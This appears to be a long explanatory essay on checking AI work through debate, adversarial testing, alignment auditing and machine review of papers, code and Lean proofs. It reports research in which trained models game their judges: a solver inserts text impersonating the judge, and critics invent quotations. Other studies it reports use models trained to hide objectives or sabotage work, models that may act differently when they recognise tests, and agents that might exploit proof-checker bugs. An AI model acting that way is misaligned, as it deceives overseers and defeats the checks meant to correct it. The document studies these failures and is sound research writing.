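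Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial effect of speaking order. But the experiment used only four mystery stories, and the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Judges may have done better on the stories where it spoke first because those mysteries were easier.

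People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%). Noticing manipulation might protect a judge, but the question about bias came after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected an argument may be quicker to call it biased.

### Training a solver against a critic

Liu and colleagues told their models which techniques to use. Training can produce such techniques without anyone asking for them, because it reinforces whatever wins. Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate, in 2018, as a training method. A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported the first success, on reading-comprehension questions, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

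A model trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to fool the judge, which is a form of reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic would prevent this. They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and did not change during training.

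In each debate, Alice writes a solution and Bob writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and gives eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The same model plays both parts and learns from both.

Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another reviewer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

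With Bob, the relationship between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed about as strong for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained Alice on the true answers. Adding the critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers.

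An improvement of two percentage points is small, and the statistics make it look more certain than it is because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. A method that stays near its peak is therefore much safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

The critic also partly made up for a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to under 50 words, Alice fooled it sooner. Letting her answer Bob's critique nearly restored the accuracy she had reached with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore help in training, even though they added little to single verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

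### Critics who exploit the judge

These results depended on a word limit for Bob. In early runs without one, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long criticism. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept the debate balanced but could prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

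Even with the limit, Bob rarely conceded by late in training. His instructions in most runs told him to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded only for defeating Alice. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations from her solution.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty mostly doesn't matter, because the developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a motivated defence lawyer, though a prosecutor would be a closer match, and say that he may lie as long as this improves Alice's answers. They still find his shouting in capital letters worrying, because a judge that responds to it may miss subtler flaws.

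In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that critics exploited the judge throughout training. The researchers used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In debates where it spoke twice, it first said the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

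Surprisingly, the solver's accuracy kept rising and ended higher than that of a solver trained without a critic. The scoring probably explains why. For each problem, the system ran eight debates and rewarded each solution for scoring above the average of the eight. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. The judge rejects most right solutions, but a right solution still earns more on average than a wrong one, so the solver keeps learning. If the judge rejected everything, the solver would learn nothing.

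The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both found that an unrestricted critic learns to exploit a weak judge, though Kenton and colleagues prevented the most serious exploitation with a word limit. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model in the other study had already nearly mastered its easier problems. Wells and colleagues' evidence that the critic improved the solver is weaker, because they compared the methods in single training runs and had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy.

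### Whether the critic needs training

A critic that isn't trained to win could not develop these habits. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) tested whether such a fixed critic would be enough, without training any models. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. They imitated training by picking the solutions that did best with the judge and the critiques that did the most damage.

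On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone produced more convincing but less accurate ones. Adding an ordinary critique to each solution removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead brought no further measurable benefit.

Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. In their early experiments, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train Bob alongside Alice. The difference in method could explain the disagreement. Picking the best of 50 existing solutions can't produce a trick that none of them contains, but thousands of training steps can gradually develop one that a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 problems in its main analysis and says its results don't settle the question. A better test would be to train the same solver once against a fixed critic and once against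 a learning critic, on the same problems and for the same time.

Improving the judge may matter as much as improving the critic. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics with different judges and no critic. Judges that were better at recognising right solutions before training tended to be fooled less in the end, though one of the better judges still accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Wang tested only 12 combinations of model and judge, and so could not fully separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap between judge and solver.

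Kenton and colleagues found another sign that the judge was the obstacle. Bob learned to classify solutions well when he was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic that can recognise the truth may still struggle to persuade a judge that is inconsistent or resists changing its verdict.

### Tasks without an answer key

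All these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers had to count errors. But a developer who has the answers can train a model on them directly, as Kenton and colleagues did to reach 77.3%. Debate would be most useful for questions without known answers, such as whether a proposed experiment is well designed or whether a summary of a long dispute is fair.

Success in mathematics may not carry over to such tasks. If Bob says that Alice added two numbers wrongly, the judge can add them again, but if he says that her experiment ignores an important cause, the judge may have to rely on how plausible he sounds. False criticism would be harder to dismiss, and the techniques Liu and colleagues tested might have more influence. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made a similar point to Quanta Magazine about the 2024 experiments, whose questions had clearly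 right and wrong answers.

Kenton and colleagues also scored only Alice's final answer, so a correct answer reached by luck through bad reasoning counted as a success. Readers of a research proposal mostly want the reasoning. Short problems are an easy test for debate because they leave little room for long, obfuscated arguments whose flaw neither side can find.

The experiments also don't show what happens when a model already has a reason to deceive. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training soon led Alice to ignore the instruction because right answers earned more reward. They call this a mild test. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two copies of a model with bad aims could cooperate to fool the judge, in which case Bob would not expose Alice's mistakes.

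One proposal for tasks without an answer key is to train with small models and use a stronger model's verdicts in place of the truth. This would be cheap, but the stronger model might share the judge's errors, and a solver that learned to exploit those errors would seem to improve. Human experts would have to grade at least a sample of the work, with enough time to check whether convincing claims are true.

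## Tests by people assigned to find a failure

Adversarial testing can work without an answer key. If a tester gets an online shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's address, the response is clearly a failure. One such response is enough to disprove the claim that the chatbot never reveals other customers' addresses.

### When a test finds nothing

A test without failures is harder to interpret. Suppose testers hold 300 randomly chosen conversations with the chatbot, and it reveals no addresses. If it failed in 1% of conversations, the chance of 300 without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result makes a failure rate above 1% unlikely, but the rate could still be a little below 1%. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have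 not yet occurred* traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

For a chatbot that holds a million conversations a month, an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate still allows 10,000 failures a month. To lower that limit to one in a million, testers would need three million conversations without a failure.

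O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* also lists independent trials and a constant probability of failure as conditions for the rule. If the 300 conversations are really 30 versions of each of ten questions, and all versions of a question succeed or fail together, the testers have run only ten trials, and the limit is about 26%. An attacker violates the condition of constant probability. If one wording in a million makes the chatbot reveal an address, 300 random conversations will almost certainly miss it, but someone who discovers that wording can use it every time.

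Adversarial testers choose their cases too, so their results don't estimate how often ordinary customers will see a failure. Finding nothing is stronger evidence of safety when the testers are better at finding flaws. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If testers who would find such a flaw 90% of the time report nothing, the chance falls to about 1%, compared with 6.7% for testers who would find it 35% of the time. Researchers can measure how often testers find flaws by giving them a system with a known flaw.

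### Assigned and sincere dissent

Committees sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a proposal regardless of personal opinion. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of research on this practice found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that groups with a devil's advocate also performed better than groups that relied on expert advice without any conflict. They report the same advantage for groups that used "dialectical inquiry", in which the opponent must also propose an alternative.

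These comparisons don't show whether an assigned opponent is as useful as a sincere one. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three advocates.

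The advocate who agreed with the assigned position is the most informative case. The group knew this person meant the arguments, but the role still seems to have weakened the arguments' effect. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

An assigned opponent therefore seems better than no opponent but worse than a sincere one. However, Nemeth and colleagues measured the solutions people came up with, not the errors they caught. Sincerity probably matters less when a tester can demonstrate a failure. If a chatbot leaks an address during a test, the leak is just as convincing whatever the tester thinks of the chatbot. Sincerity may matter more when the tester can only argue that a design is unwise.

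### Rivals who agree on a test

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted what he called adversarial collaboration between sincere opponents. Two researchers who disagree design a test together before they see the results, often with a neutral colleague as arbiter. Neither can then easily complain that the test was unfair.

Kahneman tried this with Ralph Hertwig in a 2001 paper, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The two men disagreed about a well-known mistake. After reading about a politically active woman, many people judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig expected people to stop making the mistake if they were asked how many women in a group fit each description and the wording avoided an ambiguous "and". In the joint experiments, people kept making the mistake in some of these versions, and Kahneman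 and Hertwig still disagreed about what the results meant.

A later collaboration settled more. Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that Americans' everyday happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. In 2023, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers published a joint reanalysis of Killingsworth's data. They found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people. The 2010 study had used yes-or-no questions, which could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones, so it had in effect measured unhappiness.

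In that case the rivals shared a set of data, and a difference in method could explain the conflict. However, the results of a large project on two theories of consciousness, published in 2025, contradicted some predictions of each theory without establishing which was right.

Before testing begins, developers and testers could agree in writing on what will count as a failure, so that the developer can't decide afterwards that an embarrassing result doesn't matter.

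### Searching for a hidden objective

In an "auditing game", one group deliberately trains a flaw into a model and other groups try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of the programs that score answers during training, which is a form of reward hacking. For example, the model recommended bottled water too often. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

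The other teams knew neither the objective nor the biases. They could question the model, and most could also inspect its internal workings and search its training data. Three of the four teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. That team also couldn't inspect the model's internal workings, so the results don't separate the effects of the two kinds of access.

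People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played it repeatedly. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and it often failed because it settled on a wrong hypothesis too early. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the figure to 42%. Four agents would have reached about 43% if they had failed independently and one correct report had been enough. Either the agents tended to miss the same clues, or correct reports were overlooked among wrong ones. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

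Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models in *AuditBench* (2026). Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

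| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that wrote varied passages for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |

The summaries sometimes made the agent worse. With them, it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60, though it identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64, up from 17. Agents that read the summaries asked the models far fewer questions of their own. Fingerprint examiners who know a colleague's verdict may have a similar problem.

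The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, where nine of the twelve tools lowered its score. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group most resembles a real model with an accidental flaw, so none of these figures is a good estimate of how often testers would find such a flaw. All 56 models had something to find, so the results don't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model.

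In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless models that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to classify the five models. He got all five right, which someone guessing would do one time in 32.

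The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which contained minor misbehaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. But this was a fairly easy test, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide the sabotage.

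### Testers from a rival company

A developer's own testers may share its assumptions about what could go wrong. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned, but that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse than its o3 model, which behaved best. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests for invented facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but invented more facts.

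The two companies tested somewhat different things. OpenAI wrote that some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects outside OpenAI's own priorities, such as whistleblowing and "Bizarre Behavior". It also said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on. That suggests the outside testers confirmed more known problems than they found new ones, though a company has some reason to say it was already working on its products' weaknesses.

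A test designed to make one model fail can be too easy for another. OpenAI's testers had searched for conversations that led particular OpenAI models to break their instructions. The company then replayed those conversations to the Claude models, which did better than o3. But nobody had searched as hard for conversations that would mislead Claude, and OpenAI warns that the comparison isn't like for like.

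OpenAI tested the Claude models through a public interface, without the training data that had been so useful in the auditing game. Swapping tests was therefore probably a poor way to find a hidden objective, though it was a good way to find visible misbehaviour that a company had not thought to look for.

### Papers written to please a model

Authors want good reviews, so models that review papers will face opponents even if nobody hires a testing team. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that superficial changes that left a paper's science unchanged improved its AI review about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the model had first recommended rejection. Gal warns that inflated reviews could influence human editors.

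Other researchers found similar weaknesses. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) raised model reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points without improving the science. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several reviewing systems on 50 rejected papers that the researchers had manipulated more openly. The manipulation strongly influenced every system, and one system detected it in eight papers.

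Gal's changes worked without knowledge of which model would write the review, so adding different models to a panel might not help much. Superficial improvements may also sway human reviewers, and the best way to compare them with models would be to show them the same altered papers. But a model's accuracy on papers written for people is a poor guide to its accuracy once authors know that a model will read their papers.

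### When a model recognises the test

Developers test a model to predict what it will do elsewhere. If the model can tell that it is being tested, it might behave better than usual, or worse because it assumes that nothing it does has real consequences. Bridge tests don't have this problem, because a bridge carries a lorry the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it. A witness does know that cross-examination is a test, but the court only needs the answers given there and doesn't have to predict how the witness will behave elsewhere.

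*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For each of the three large American companies, the newest model tested did best among that company's models, so models released since may do better.

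These scores probably overstate how often models notice a test without prompting, because the researchers asked them directly. Some of the apparent skill can also come from irrelevant clues. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude models as more like real use, so a careless choice of transcripts could change which model appeared best at recognizing tests.

More realistic tests help to a degree. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could not reliably distinguish real use from real tasks run in the institute's improved testing environment. When prompted, they could still distinguish alignment tests from harmless everyday use, perhaps because few ordinary users give a model an opportunity to do something seriously wrong. But a real opportunity would look unusual too, so this comparison doesn't show that models could distinguish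 a real opportunity from a staged one.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues (2026), in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. However, a model may recognise a test without saying so. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising tests, and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed.

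At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. That was reasonable, because a pass is no evidence of safety if the model would pass whether or not it was safe.

### Running the same test again

Developers can reset a model, so they can repeat a single test thousands of times. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Runs from one fixed state meet the conditions for the rule of three unusually well, because no run can affect the next and the probability of failure stays constant. Three thousand runs without a failure therefore put the upper limit on the failure rate in that situation at about 0.1%, but they don't measure the failure rate for a differently worded request.

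Developers can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same conversation with and without an obvious sign that it is a test, then comparing how often the model misbehaves. A difference would show that the sign affects behaviour. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

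## Machine checking in daily use, in science, software and courts

Conferences, software companies and mathematicians now routinely use machine checkers, and courts are deciding how to handle machine-produced material. The evidence on these uses covers whether people like the checks, whether the checks find real errors, and whether the work improves. These are separate questions, because an author can be grateful for a mistaken criticism, and a real error can go unfixed after a reviewer finds it.

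### A machine review for every paper

AAAI-26, a large artificial intelligence conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in its main review process one model-written review. These reviews were labeled as model-written, appeared beside at least two human reviews, and contained no score or recommendation. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper.

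OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed each paper in five stages. It assessed whether the evidence supported the main claim ("story"), whether the writing was clear, whether the experiments used suitable data and comparisons, whether the equations and proofs were correct, and how much the paper added to published work. It could run code in the third and fourth stages and search the web in the fifth. It then combined its findings in a draft review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. A second OpenAI model screened the reviews for problems such as offensive remarks, and people inspected those it flagged.

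To test the system, the organisers had a newer OpenAI model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system with a model given a single instruction to review the paper.

| Kind of planted error | Detection rate, single instruction | Detection rate, full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Experiments | 51.6% | 75.5% |
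| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% |

Asking one model several narrow questions clearly worked better than asking one broad question, but the final review left out some of the findings. For example, the stage devoted to significance detected 53.2% of significance errors, more than the final review included.

Two people inspected 35 of the benchmark's planted errors and agreed that only 22 were serious enough for a reviewer to mention, so the system may have been right not to mention some of the errors it missed. The benchmark also didn't count false positives or test human reviewers, so it can't show whether the system was better than people.

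The conference's survey compared the model's reviews with human ones. It drew 5,834 voluntary responses, each about one review, and on average the model's reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, their largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). On the other three criteria, respondents thought the model dwelt more on minor issues, made more technical errors and gave slightly more wrong or unhelpful suggestions than human reviewers did. In written comments, they complained most often that it judged novelty and importance poorly.

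These averages may overstate the model's advantage. Respondents knew which reviews the model had written, and the averages combine responses from authors and committee members. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about the model's. If authors rate all reviews more harshly, combining the groups lowers the average for human reviews more than the average for the model's. Committee members did prefer the model's reviews less strongly than authors did.

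About 47% of the committee members who responded said the model had found concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

Nobody knows whether the conference accepted better papers as a result, because every paper got a model's review, leaving no comparison group. Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that had one, in which James Zou and collaborators gave human reviewers a model's comments on roughly 20,000 randomly chosen reviews. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, but this doesn't show that decisions improved. NeurIPS has also designed an experiment in which consenting reviewers work with a model under different conditions.

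### Reviews that beat paid experts

The AAAI reviewers were volunteers handling twice as many submissions as the year before. The human reviewers in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) had much better conditions. They worked for rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to read a full draft and write at least one and a half pages of constructive comments before the author sends it to a journal. King and Worthington collected 124 drafts with 134 human reviews. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 review each draft both with the human reviewers' instructions and with instructions designed for a model plus access to web search.

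The model judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared the two reviews of each draft in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that a model had written one of the reviews. King and Worthington report that the model's review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area of assessment. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors chose the model's review in 26 of their 30 judgements. The model's reviews also made about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones and cited no invented sources.

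GPT-5.5 made its overall choice from the reviews alone, so a plausible but mistaken criticism could have affected its choice. But when GPT-5.5 could also read the draft, it still preferred the model's review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026). Claude and GPT-5.5 may also miss the same flaws, as models from different companies often do, and a human reviewer who noticed one of those flaws would get too little credit.

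The editors are a better check on that, but they saw only ten drafts. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports that critics suspect the editors were not specialists in the papers' subjects, and notes that nearly all the papers were quantitative. Erz still thinks models are excellent at reviewing papers, and uses them to review drafts before showing the drafts to colleagues.

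Dolan describes two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did about 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, but two editors at a cardiology journal rated models' reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

King and Worthington's results are strong evidence that informed readers prefer a good model's advice. Their study did not test whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or what would happen if science as a whole switched to model reviewers. The reviews were also meant to help authors, not an editor choosing what to publish.

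Models may be much worse at choosing which papers to accept. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 conference that accepted less than a quarter of submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. The researchers had not told the models how selective to be, and newer models may be stricter, but a reviewer that accepts almost everything is little help to an editor who can accept only a quarter of submissions.

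### Checks before submission

An author who is warned privately before the deadline has more reason to fix a mistake than to defend it. In January 2026, another machine-learning conference, ICML, let authors send their drafts to a Google tool that showed its comments only to them. The tool handled about 4,500 papers. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 92.1% of the 869 authors who answered a survey said they would use it again.

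Their answers about what they changed are better evidence of improvement than their satisfaction is. Of those whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said the comments had prompted them to run new experiments. But satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond, and the tool's developers helped write the report. The survey also can't show whether the new experiments made any paper's conclusions more accurate.

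Counting errors in finished papers avoids relying on authors' opinions. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes such a count in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Gehrunger and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol pick out the main theorems of mathematics preprints, papers posted online without peer review, and search for counterexamples. The number 2 is a counterexample to the claim that all prime numbers are odd. Their procedure then verified each counterexample and graded the error.

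The model reported major errors, which require reworking a central claim, in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only two of 137 (1.5%) from August and September 2026. At the earlier rate, the chance of two or fewer such papers would be about 1%, so the drop is probably not just luck. The share of papers with minor errors also fell, from 30% to 16%.

Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors now check their papers with a model and fix what it finds. But newer papers may also contain more arguments written by models, and errors in those may be harder for a model to find. Another search by a similar model can't easily show whether the errors are fewer or just better hidden, because it would tend to miss whatever the authors' model had missed. Human specialists could find out by examining a sample of the recent papers.

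### Code that models write and review

Software offers more direct evidence about outcomes, because developers often notice when a faulty change causes problems and then undo it. Anthropic's Claude models write about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains how the company checks that code.

Before anyone else sees a proposed change, Claude tests it and a second Claude agent reviews it without having seen the first agent's work on it. Several agents then search for bugs in parallel, others vote on each reported bug, and the system ranks the bugs that survive the vote by severity. A separate review covers security. A program also estimates the change's risk, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Anthropic's employees use the new version before customers do, and the team can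 quickly undo a change that causes problems.

Unlike the majority votes in most panels of model judges, this vote is used to remove false positives, and one agent is enough to report a bug. This keeps some of the advantage of an editor who acts on a single good objection. But if all the agents overlook the same bug, there is nothing to vote on, and if the voters share a misconception, they may discard a real bug.

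From June to September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. The total number of bad changes may not have fallen, however. If the team had at first accepted 1,000 changes and undone 50, a doubling and a 40% drop would mean 2,000 accepted and 60 undone.

This is better evidence than a survey, but it doesn't show that the reviews caused the improvement, because the models writing the code may have improved over the same months. Bugs also don't count as failures if nobody has noticed them yet or if developers fix them without undoing the change.

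In earlier figures reported by the news site daily.dev, Anthropic said that the share of changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the system, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. But a substantive comment doesn't always identify a real error, and a busy engineer may ignore a bad finding instead of marking it.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the pseudonymous programmer paddo (2026) objects that every model in Anthropic's process is a Claude model, so the reviewers may share blind spots with each other and with the author. Paddo's own process adds a review by another company's model. In 29 of 51 cases where such a review followed one by Claude, the second model found at least one serious bug. One bug made the program count a refund twice after a payment service timed out.

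Paddo calls these figures a signal rather than a benchmark. The 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, and one large change accounted for 12 of them. Some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The comparison also lacks a control, such as a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Claude decided which of the other models' findings were real, so it may have rejected real bugs that it could not recognise.

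A separate test by paddo supports the objection more directly. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while a Google model passed them every time. On another task, no company's model succeeded. These results fit the panel experiments, in which mixing model families usually helped, though not by much. A company that already pays for several reviews by one model can replace one of them with a review by a different model at little extra cost. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes a company that has an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model review each change separately.

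More rounds of review are not always better. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds overnight. Each repair can introduce a new bug for the next round to find. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Anthropic also turns every past incident into a test for its reviewing system, and keeps a change to the system only if the score improves. A journal could likewise test its review process on papers it has retracted.

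Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion make a larger difference. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends tests in which a program generates thousands of random inputs and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. For example, compressing any file and then unpacking it should return the original. Random inputs don't reflect the assumptions of the agent that wrote the code. Someone still has to choose the right rule, and code that passes on a thousand inputs may still fail on the next.

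### Checking every step of a proof

A proof checker can provide that guarantee for mathematics. Lean, the best-known one now, is a language in which people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

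The work exposed errors in the published proof, most of them minor. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that a published argument for one important part, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, was flawed. They proved the theorem by another route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Gehrunger's method could not have found this error, because a true theorem has no counterexamples.

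The kernel's errors are unrelated to the models' because it checks each step against formal rules. Two models may accept the same false step because it resembles many true ones in their training text, but the kernel wasn't trained on that text. It rejects a step that breaks the rules, however persuasive the surrounding argument is and however many times an agent tries.

The kernel is itself a program and can contain errors. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a "soundness bug", a fault that could let it accept an invalid proof. An ordinary mistake in a proof would rarely trigger such a fault, but agents rewarded for accepted proofs might find it by searching, which would be reward hacking. Checking the finished proof with a separately written kernel reduces this risk. Lean also lets an author leave a gap with the word "sorry" or add new assumptions,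 so anyone who relies on a proof has to check for both.

Xena recommends testing AI-written Lean code before trusting it, and reports that in many cases nobody has yet done so systematically. OpenAI, for example, released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It has since retracted three because of a sign error, none of which included Lean code.

### Whether the statement is the intended one

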